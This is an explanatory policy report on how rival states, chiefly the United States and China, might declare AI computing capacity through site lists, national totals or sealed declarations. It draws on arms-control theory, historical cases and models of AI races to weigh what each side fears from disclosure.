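# National totals or site lists: how much AI computing capacity rival states would declare

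## What a declaration of computing capacity contains

In a declaration of computing capacity, a government tells another government or an international body how much hardware its country has for artificial intelligence (AI). The idea comes from arms control. The United States and Russia, for example, spent decades reporting their nuclear missiles and bombers to each other so that they had counts to compare with treaty limits.

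If the United States and China ever did the same for AI, they could choose among several forms of declaration. A site list names each data center with its location and capacity. A national total gives a single figure for the country, and a capacity band gives a range. A delayed declaration gives figures for an earlier date. In a sealed declaration, a government cryptographically fixes the full contents at the outset and opens them part by part later. Published proposals for AI agreements do not appear to compare these forms side by side, so most of the arguments for choosing one over another have to come from arms-control experience and from reasoning about how data centers differ from missiles.

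### Chips, clusters and sites

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models. It performs simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, on many numbers at once. Training produces a model and takes weeks or months for the largest ones. Serving means running the finished model for users.

One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so engineers connect thousands of them into a cluster, a set of AI chips that can work on one task. A site is one data center or campus that houses AI chips. A large site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is a little more than 100,000 American homes use on average. One campus may hold several clusters that belong to different companies, and a company with fast enough links can train a single model across two or more campuses. A site list therefore shows what each campus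 holds, but not necessarily the largest task the hardware could take on.

A plain count of chips would mislead, because chips differ widely in speed. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, rates the H100 at about 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format common in training. Its older A100 reaches 312 trillion and its newer B200 about 2,250 trillion. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one H100. An A100 counts as about 0.32 of a unit and a B200 as about 2.3. For a whole country,

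capacity = sum over all chip types of (number of chips × speed of that chip ÷ speed of an H100).

A country with 100,000 chips of each of these three types would thus declare about 360,000 H100-equivalents.

The declared total depends on which kind of speed the two governments agree to measure. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for the Chinese market, to fit under American export limits. The H20 does arithmetic at only about 15 percent of an H100's speed, but it moves data in and out of memory slightly faster, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can serve users. A million H20s would count as about 150,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed and about 1.2 million by memory speed. Converting Chinese-made chips would also mean relying on their manufacturers' ratings, and the share of these chips may well grow. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering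 few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip its companies can buy under license, while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A declaration also has to define whose chips it counts. A national total normally covers everything on a country's territory, so China's figure would exclude chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, and the American figure would exclude an American company's data center in Brazil. The rented chips concern Washington. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using them there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. If two governments exchanged territorial totals,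 they would leave out all of this overseas capacity unless they added a line for it.

### An example, and what capacity does not measure

Two invented countries make the forms easier to compare. The leader has 12 million H100-equivalents at 120 sites, an average of 100,000 per site. The follower has 1.5 million at 50 sites, an average of 30,000. The leader therefore has eight times the capacity, and its average site is more than three times as large. Outside estimates of real capacity also give the United States a lead of several to one over China.

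Computing capacity is an imperfect measure of the capability gap, which is the difference between what two states can do with AI. One reason is that some algorithms use computation more efficiently than others. If the follower's researchers find training methods that need half the computation for the same result, its 1.5 million units do the work of 3 million, and the leader's effective advantage shrinks from eightfold to fourfold.

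The split between training and serving matters as much. Suppose the leader uses three quarters of its chips to serve paying customers, and the follower uses half. The leader then has 3 million units left for training and the follower has 750,000, so the lead is again four to one. Under both assumptions, the lead in training is only two to one.

Utilization can move the ratio in either direction. Chips in large training runs commonly reach a third to a half of their rated speed because they spend much of the time waiting for data from one another. Good engineering brings them closer to the rated speed. Some chips sit unused in a warehouse until a site has power for them.

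Capacity still limits what a country can train, and serving capacity also matters because it determines how many copies of a model can work at once. Operators can also move chips from serving to training if the network connecting them is good enough. A rival would be unwise to treat the leader's 9 million serving units as permanently irrelevant to the competition.

### Four kinds of information

A declaration can reveal each site's location and size, the country's total capacity, and how fast that total grows. Governments can disclose these separately. For example, the leading state could publish a map of its 120 sites without their sizes, or list the sizes without the locations. Anyone who has all the sizes can add them up to get the total, but nobody can work out the individual sizes from the total alone.

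To show growth, a declaration needs at least two dated figures, or one figure and a list of what is under construction. Growth can also be read in more than one way. Suppose that over a year the leader's capacity goes from 12 to 18 million and the follower's from 1.5 to 3 million. The ratio falls from eight to one to six to one, so the follower's officials can report that they are catching up. But the absolute gap widens from 10.5 to 15 million, so they could just as truthfully report that they are falling behind.

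### Three audiences

Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. A figure released to the public reaches the other state, third countries, commercial competitors, and people who live near the sites. Those residents have become politically important in the United States, where midterm voters from both parties opposed unrestrained data center growth, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A government might therefore hesitate to publish a site list because of domestic opposition, apart from any concern about China.

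A confidential exchange between the two states keeps the data from the public and commercial competitors, but it still gives each state's data to its rival, whose use of it is what each side worries about.

The remaining option is for states to give the details to an inspecting body that must keep them confidential. It checks the details and tells the member states only whether the declaration is accurate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, works roughly this way. No such body exists for computing. A new one would have to recruit staff, and they might still leak the details, although a duty of confidentiality would make this less likely.

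An agreement could also give each audience different information. The leader might publish its total of 12 million, tell the follower how many sites it has, and give the full list of sites only to inspectors.

### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that everything in it is true, and complete, meaning that it includes everything the agreement covers. Suppose inspectors visit all 50 of the follower's declared sites and find 1.5 million H100-equivalents, exactly as declared. The declaration is correct. But if the country also has a 51st site with 300,000 H100-equivalents, the declaration is incomplete because it omits a sixth of the country's capacity. Inspectors could not discover the missing site by checking the 50 declared sites more carefully. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where before 1991 its inspectors regularly confirmed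 the declared nuclear material while a secret weapons program continued.

With a national total, the distinction largely disappears, because one hidden site is enough to make the single figure false.

A declaration could be incomplete even if the government had not planned to cheat. CNA's report mentions a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. A company that holds smuggled chips has a reason to hide them from its own government, and a government that learns of them has a reason not to report them to the country whose export laws the buyer broke. A declaration regime between the United States and China would face this problem from the start unless the two sides agreed in advance what would happen to such chips.

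### Four possible obligations

What a declaration must contain depends on what the two states have promised each other. They might have promised only to exchange information, or they might have agreed to a cap on national capacity, a limit on the largest cluster or training run, or a halt.

The least demanding agreement is one in which the two states only exchange information about their capacity. Neither accepts a limit, so a state can break the agreement only by giving false figures or none. If the purpose is to avoid being surprised by the other's growth, a national total for a stated date may be enough, and even rough figures have some use.

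A cap on national capacity requires frequent declarations of the total in an agreed unit. Suppose the cap is 15 million H100-equivalents and the leader has 12 million, growing by 50 percent a year. The leader would reach the cap in under seven months, so figures that arrive a year late would reveal the breach too late. Small errors matter less. The follower's hidden 300,000 units would lower the true ratio from eight to one to about 6.7 to one, which would be unwelcome to the leader but hardly decisive.

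The total is almost useless for checking a limit on the largest cluster. The leader's 12 million units could sit in 120 equal sites of 100,000, or in one site of 3 million and 119 of about 76,000 each. Both arrangements have the same total and number of sites, but only the second would break a limit of, say, 200,000 units per cluster. The other side needs at least the size of each site, and also some knowledge of how the chips inside are connected and whether they work together with chips elsewhere.

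A limit on the training run requires still more, because the amount of computation in a run depends on time as well as hardware:

computation = number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed achieved × duration.

A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed performs about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Half as many chips do the same in 180 days. A country could therefore comply with any plausible limit on cluster size and still exceed a limit on the number of operations in a training run by training for longer. Inspectors would need records of how the chips had been used, which a list of sites does not include.

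A halt would temporarily stop the growth of capacity or the training of more powerful models. To check a halt on growth, inspectors need a starting figure for every site and updates on chip deliveries and construction. To check a halt on training, they need to distinguish training from serving existing models, which may still be allowed and also keeps a cluster busy. A complete declaration is also far more important under a halt than under a cap. If everyone else has stopped, the follower's hidden site with 300,000 units could be doing the only large training run in the world. This risk is one reason draft treaties for a halt require site lists.

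### Where the United States and China stand

The talks between the two governments have so far dealt with risks and incidents. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, Bessent had said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*), but the proposal under discussion was an alert system.

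Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* reported that the incident channel was still not operational days before Trump and Xi held their follow-up meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

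Press accounts do not mention declarations of computing capacity, and they leave it unclear whether the dialogue itself held a formal session in November. On 10 November, Bessent set out an agenda that covered the testing of advanced models, human judgment and incident alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Before the summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

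## What the leading and the lagging power each fear from disclosure

Arms races cost both sides money, yet rivals seldom agree to stop them. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this rarity mostly to the information that such agreements require. To prove that it is complying, a state has to let its rival inspect it, and what the rival learns may help the rival in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and model it mathematically.

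Coe and Vaynman's model is about weapons, but it also applies to declarations of computing capacity. They count voluntary reports, along with inspections and overflights, as ways a state can open itself to monitoring. They add that a rival can use the reports to infer things the state never meant to disclose.

### A model of when rivals can agree

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, have to divide something valuable in every period. B can try to arm, and A monitors B. For AI computing, A might be the leader and B the follower, tempted to secretly build data centers beyond an agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

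At the start of a period, A either proposes a division or takes a costly step against B, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms buildup. The costly step ends the game in conflict. If A proposes a division, B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the proposal. Rejection also means conflict. After accepting, B decides whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, A knows at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, B can try again, but A may detect the attempt. A never detects an attempt that did not happen.

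The values in the right-hand column are invented for a numerical example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period's value relative to this one's | 0.9 |
| 1/(1 − δ) | Total value of all periods, at 1 unit per period | 10 |
| k | Cost to B of one attempt to arm | 0.27 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.2 |
| τc | Chance that A detects an attempt when B is closed | 0.3 |
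| τo | The same chance when B is open | above 0.3 |
| Wc(A), Wc(B) | What conflict is worth to A and to B when B is closed | 6.5 and 3 |
| Wo(A), Wo(B) | What conflict is worth to A and to B when B is open | depends on τo |
| Wn(B) | What conflict is worth to B once it has armed | 6 |
| Vc(A), Vc(B) | What A and B get if they never make a deal | 6.5 and 3 |
| Vp(A), Vp(B) | What A and B get after A catches B cheating on a deal | depends on the deal |
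| S | Surplus from a deal: 1/(1 − δ) − Vp(A) − Vp(B) | 0.5 |

Without a deal, B tries to arm, because an attempt uses 0.27 units and has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.2 × (6 − 3) = 0.54. If A tolerated this, B would use up about 0.96 units on its attempts over time. Conflict destroys only 0.5 units, so A does better to act at once. That leaves the two sides with 9.5 of the 10 units, and a deal could save the other 0.5.

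In a closed deal, B promises not to arm, A offers a more generous division in return, and A relies on its own satellites and spies to catch cheating. Such a deal is possible if

δ × [λ + τc × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δ × λ × [Wn(B) − Vp(B)].

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the surplus B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because B succeeds in arming or because A detects the attempt. After a closed deal collapses, both sides get what they would have had without one, so Vp(B) is 3. The right side is then 0.27, and the left side is 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.5, or about 0.20. B would therefore cheat, so no closed deal is possible. For one to be possible, A would need at least a 50 percent chance of detecting an attempt, and it has only 30 percent.

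B can raise the chance of detection by opening up. If openness gave A information only about B's arming, the two could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because B could open up until it no longer gained from cheating. In the example, a 50 percent chance of detection would be enough.

Openness usually tells A other things as well, and this improves A's prospects in a conflict. An open deal therefore has to meet two conditions. It must satisfy the same inequality as before, with τo in place of τc. Because A can now punish cheating while B is still exposed, Vp(A) and Vp(B) become Wo(A) and Wo(B). The deal must also satisfy

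1 + δ × Wo(A) − k + δ × [λ × Wn(B) + (1 − λ) × Vc(B)] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

This inequality compares the total value with what each side could get by breaking the deal openly. A could turn on B while B is exposed, and B could shut out the monitors and then arm. If these two options together are worth more than the total, no division will satisfy both sides. With the example's numbers, conflict may be worth at most 6.7 units to A, compared with 6.5 when B is closed.

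Suppose that every ten percentage points of extra detection shift 0.04 units of conflict value from B to A. Because this weakens B when it is unarmed, B gains slightly more from arming, and the detection needed to deter it rises from 50 to 55 percent. A prefers conflict only above 80 percent, so any level between 55 and 80 percent supports a deal. If the same ten points shift 0.1 units, A needs 70 percent detection to deter cheating but would exploit B's openness above 50 percent. No level of openness then satisfies both sides, even though both would gain from a deal.

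The terms of an agreement affect how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the state already has a hundred. For the same reason, a hidden computing site matters more under a halt than under a cap.

### Iraq, Britain and the Cold War

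After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had deceived nuclear inspectors before the war, and it concealed parts of its weapons work for years afterward, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended its programs, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside the country, and only intrusive inspections could have settled the matter.

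But those inspections endangered Saddam himself. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the two countries could have avoided the 2003 war, but this is harder to show than Saddam's fear of the inspectors.

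Giving details only to an international body removes the trade-off if both states trust that body to keep secrets, but Iraq had good reason not to trust such a body.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that limits on land and air forces would have required, because inspectors would have seen how little it had. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to defend France against a German attack. Ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise, so they were hiding their weakness from France as much as from Germany.

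The same governments did limit battleships, in treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies and newspapers could count them, so nobody needed inspections. Outsiders can likewise learn at least the location and approximate size of a very large data center without inspecting it.

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed the trade-off between inspection and secrecy throughout the Cold War. In a 1951 report, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal weapons but would also disclose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides solved the problem in their 1987 treaty. The United States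 agreed to seek access to only one production facility and devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

In these cases, the main evidence for a severe trade-off is what officials said, and officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always cite security. By the mid-1980s, for example, Soviet leaders had decided that their own military resisted inspections mostly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Other factors also affect whether rivals reach agreements. Vaynman argues that they are more likely to do so when political upheaval in one country makes its intentions harder to read.

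### How far AI computing fits

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make the trade-off severe, and focus on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and states need closer monitoring to detect violations when it is low. Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. If a technology is highly integrated, an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, some more than once as the technology changed, and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

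| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements faced few technical obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: states reached almost no agreements |

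A state has more to fear from inspections when the inspected technology is integrated with the rest of its military and economy. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States let them in because a nuclear plant contains few secrets about tanks or aircraft. Satellites were more integrated, since by the 1980s the armed forces and private companies both depended on them. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much.

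Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to fall into it. However, their argument is about algorithms. They expect military systems to look like civilian ones except deep in the source code, which states will refuse to show. They also excluded components such as microprocessors from their cases, so their data do not test the theory on anything like an AI chip. They acknowledge that most of the excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and widely used, and that states have had little reason to limit them.

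By their criteria, AI chips do badly on distinguishability. Companies and armed forces can use the same chips in the same kinds of buildings, and an operator can switch from commercial to military work by loading different software. But a cap on national capacity would count every AI chip regardless of its use, so inspectors would only have to tell AI chips from other computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study of verification methods, notes that AI chips are not physically very distinct, though their cooling equipment may be. A limit on military training runs would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to find out what each cluster was doing.

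Integration is also high, since the same data center may serve a bank, a hospital and a ministry of defense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, notes that AI chips often share buildings with other chips and asks governments to separate them where possible. Integration makes inspections risky because someone who visits a building to check a declared figure could learn about the other computers there. It has less effect on the declaration itself when a state gives only a national total, which reveals nothing about those computers.

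AI computing therefore falls between nuclear material and satellites. It is closest to nuclear material when the two governments have agreed only to count chips at large, dedicated sites, and closest to satellites when they have agreed to restrict what the chips may do.

### What the leader fears

The leader's most obvious worry is that a rival could use a site list to choose targets. North Korea has objected to declaring its nuclear sites for the same reason. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that if a rival expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, it might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, using conventional weapons or a cyberattack in the hope of keeping the war limited.

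A rival can find large buildings without a list, so each site's computing capacity may be more useful to it than the address. A national total would not reveal how capacity is divided among sites. Suppose one of the leader's 120 sites holds 3 million of the country's 12 million H100-equivalents. An attacker who knew this would see that cutting that site's power would remove a quarter of the country's capacity. Spies could also use the site figures to decide whom to recruit. The staff of the largest clusters are most worth recruiting, because a company is most likely to train its best model there.

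Most American data centers belong to private companies, which have their own reasons to object to disclosure. The size and opening dates of a company's sites help competitors estimate when it can train its next model and how many customers it can serve. A list that included planned sites could raise the price of land and electricity before the company had bought either. Industry has shaped arms control before. According to Vaynman and Volpe, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 to protect trade secrets. AI companies would probably do the same. A national total would reveal much less about each company, unless one company owned most of the capacity.

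A total creates a different problem for the leader, because it could spur the follower to build faster. If the leader declares 12 million units and the follower has 1.5 million, the follower's officials can use the figure to ask for a larger budget, much as fears of a "missile gap" helped justify American missile programs around 1960. Coe and Vaynman cite earlier research finding that a state may hide its strength, even at the risk of war, because an opponent who knew about it would take effective countermeasures.

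The leader might also hope that a large figure would discourage its rival, but it could publish that figure without an agreement. Coe and Vaynman assume that states already publish whatever helps them. States therefore keep secret mostly what they expect would harm them if disclosed, although governments may misjudge this, and companies may keep figures secret for purely commercial reasons.

### What the follower fears

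For the follower, the same two totals would reveal its weakness. Other countries choosing whose AI services to depend on might prefer the state with eight times the capacity, and the leader might demand more in negotiations. Coe and Vaynman's model includes this bargaining effect. They point out in their appendix that without a deal, B stays closed even though A already knows that B is arming. B does this to protect its position in a possible conflict, because A would make less generous offers if it knew more. A follower could therefore refuse to declare its capacity even if it had not broken any agreement and did not plan to.

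The lagging power also has to consider that disclosure would help its rival judge whether export controls work. The United States has to guess how well its restrictions on chip sales to China work. With an annual Chinese total, it could measure their effect. If capacity doubled despite the controls, officials in Washington would have a reason to look for gaps, and if it barely grew, they would know that the controls were working and should stay.

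A declaration that listed chip types could also reveal how many restricted chips the lagging power had obtained outside licensed sales. Suppose it declares 200,000 chips of a restricted model, and the manufacturer's records show 50,000 licensed deliveries. Investigators would know that the other 150,000 had arrived by other routes. With a site list, they would also know where those chips were and could trace the supply routes back through the companies that installed them. A national total in H100-equivalents would hide this, because many mixtures of imported and domestic chips could produce the same figure.

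Chinese supercomputing offers a possible precedent. The TOP500 is a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, based on test results that operators submit voluntarily. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 to 2017, and in 2019 China had more than 200 of the 500 entries. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to several Chinese supercomputing institutions in 2015 and to others in 2019 and 2021. By 2021, specialists believed that China was running two machines capable of at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would have put them at or near the top. Neither appeared in the ranking, and the number of Chinese entries later fell below 100.

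Chinese researchers published work done on one of the new machines and won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing. But the operators did not release the standard test result that would have allowed a direct comparison with American machines. Western specialists usually explain this as an attempt to avoid further sanctions. The timing fits, but that evidence is circumstantial, and the number of Chinese entries in the ranking fell partly because many earlier ones were ordinary commercial clusters that dropped out as faster machines appeared.

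The argument against disclosure is more explicit in China's nuclear policy. The government does not publish how many warheads it has. Its officials prefer openness about intentions, above all the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and they say that the states with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. Chinese scholars, among them Li Bin of Tsinghua University, have argued that uncertainty protects a small arsenal because an attacker who does not know how many missiles there are cannot be sure of destroying them all. Equal transparency would then favor the stronger side, which has enough missiles to survive an attack even if its rival can count them.

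Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists stress "asymmetric strategic stability", a balance in which both powers remain vulnerable to each other although one is stronger. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States.

The argument carries over to computing only in part. Hidden missiles deter an attack because a state can strike back with them, which it cannot do directly with hidden AI chips. Uncertainty about the follower's capacity could even harm the follower, if the leader overestimated that capacity and tightened export controls as a precaution. A common disclosure rule would still affect the two states differently, because the follower depends partly on imports that the leader can restrict. The leader can buy the best chips freely, and nobody can use its declaration to cut off its supply.

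### Replies to these fears

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes between declaring who owns AI chips and declaring how the chips are used. Declarations of use would contain AI companies' most valuable property, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the code that produced them. A rival who stole these could use them immediately. A list of data centers is less sensitive because it does not help a competitor build anything.

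A rival could use a site list to choose military targets. One reply is that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that a state can deter attacks or shield its sites. The comparison holds only partly, because both superpowers had submarines at sea that could retaliate after an attack on every declared base, and their missile silos were built to withstand explosions, while data centers are fragile. Still, an attack on a data center in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power, which is a strong deterrent.

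The distinction between ownership and use helps the follower less, because its concerns about smuggled chips and export controls are about ownership. The most sensitive detail may be the type of chip. Baker and colleagues also note that the locations of known clusters could inform enforcement after a violation, which they say could include export controls, cyberattacks and military strikes. A follower would want to know what prevents its rival from using the data the same way when there has been no violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that technology for protecting confidential data could also protect ownership declarations, though many of the tools they describe do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined state.

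Katzke and Futerman agree with Vaynman and Volpe that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they think the trade-off between verification and secrecy is mild for a project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need the very largest data centers, which would set it apart from most civilian work. Superintelligence would not yet be part of the economy, because nobody would have finished building it. States could protect other secrets by keeping the training clusters away from chips that run AI for their armed forces. Rivals can already see construction on this scale by satellite, so checking it would give them no new information.

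They add that states should tolerate some leakage because the alternative is so dangerous. In their view, each state would prefer to hold back and would race only if it expected the other to. Verification can therefore fall well short of perfect, as long as it keeps each state confident that the other is holding back.

The claim that verification would reveal nothing new is the weakest part of this argument. A satellite image shows a building and its cooling equipment but not which chips are inside, how they are connected or how many are running, and a limit on training would require those details. The civilian economy may also be harder to separate from the project than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Companies train commercial models on their largest clusters, so an observer could not tell whether a site belongs to a superintelligence project.

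Katzke and Futerman's case also depends on training remaining concentrated. They acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or needed much less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* already treats dispersed clusters as a serious problem, because many ordinary data centers have enough power to host one. It cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 7,000 H100s each. The trade-off may well be as mild as Katzke and Futerman think for an agreement about a few campuses with hundreds of thousands of chips, but if the agreement has to cover sites of 10 megawatts, the two governments would have to open hundreds of ordinary commercial buildings to their rival or to inspectors both trust.

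## Whether knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

The leader and the follower each have reasons to hide their capacity, but it is unclear whether hiding it makes their competition safer. Rivals may hurry and take more risks if they learn that they are close, but may slow down if they learn that they are far apart. National totals would reveal the gap directly, so these effects matter in deciding whether to publish them.

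Researchers have modeled two dangers. One is that a state skimps on safety to win and causes a disaster that harms everyone. The other is that a state arms itself or attacks because of what it knows or suspects about its rival. Knowing the gap can reduce one danger and increase the other.

### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of disaster.

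A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes the winner.

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The right-hand column shows the results of their formulas for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

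| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ ÷ (e × number of teams) | 0 |
| Only its own capability | own capability ÷ (e × number of teams − e + 1) | 33 percent |
| Every team's capability | for the winner, its lead over the second team ÷ e | 42 percent |

A team that does not know any team's capabilities expects to win half the time. If it cuts its safety from 1 to 0.98, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, but in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it runs an extra 2 percent risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to take the risk.

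A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. In the example, it sets its safety level at half its capability. The stronger team still wins, so the risk of disaster is high only if both teams are weak.

When both teams know both capabilities, the risk depends on the gap. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. Doing so would probably cause a disaster, but the follower would still try, because with enmity at 1 it considers losing just as bad. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to 0.3, where the follower could not overtake it even with no safety at all. This leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster.

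Disclosure therefore raises the risk when the gap is narrow and lowers it when the gap is wide. If the two teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the risk is 5 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 90 percent when each also knows the other's. If they are 1.6 and 0.4, disclosure lowers the risk from 20 percent to zero. With these settings, disclosure raises the risk whenever the follower has more than half the leader's capability.

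The average risk also depends on the settings. If µ is 4 instead of 2, the risk is 8 percent without disclosure and 23 percent with it. But if both e and µ are 0.5, disclosure lowers the risk from 78 to 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally makes the race more dangerous, except when enmity is low and capability matters little.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out an important possible response to declarations of computing capacity, in which a follower learns it is behind and buys more chips. Capability also depends on more than hardware. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real AI developers may be close to the model's condition in which nobody knows anything, because they know their own resources but not how hard the problem is. Two governments could exchange exact totals and still not know which of them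 was closer to a breakthrough.

### When the stronger side can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × score 1) ÷ [exp(m × score 1) + exp(m × score 2)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 60 percent of the time if m is 2 and 88 percent if m is 10. If m is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the older model.

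Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated the risk for an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. When m is below about 6, the race is safer if both states know both capabilities than if each knows only its own. When m is above about 6, the race is more dangerous if both states know both. The race is always at least as safe when neither state knows any capability as when each knows only its own.

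The two papers are therefore consistent. Disclosure does most harm when two states are close and a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In an even race, a state that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance from 50 to 73 percent if m is 10, but only to 55 percent if m is 2. When cutting safety helps less, both states take more precautions. Secrecy can also do harm when luck matters, because a weak state that does not know its rival's capability may cut safety and still win.

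Even in a highly decisive race, disclosure may do little harm. For the same enmity and maximum capability, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 percent with or without disclosure.

Decisiveness can also change during a race, as Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American and British governments believed a bomb was within reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy safer near the end. If they are right, an exchange of totals that calms both sides today could become harmful once each believes it is close to a decisive system.

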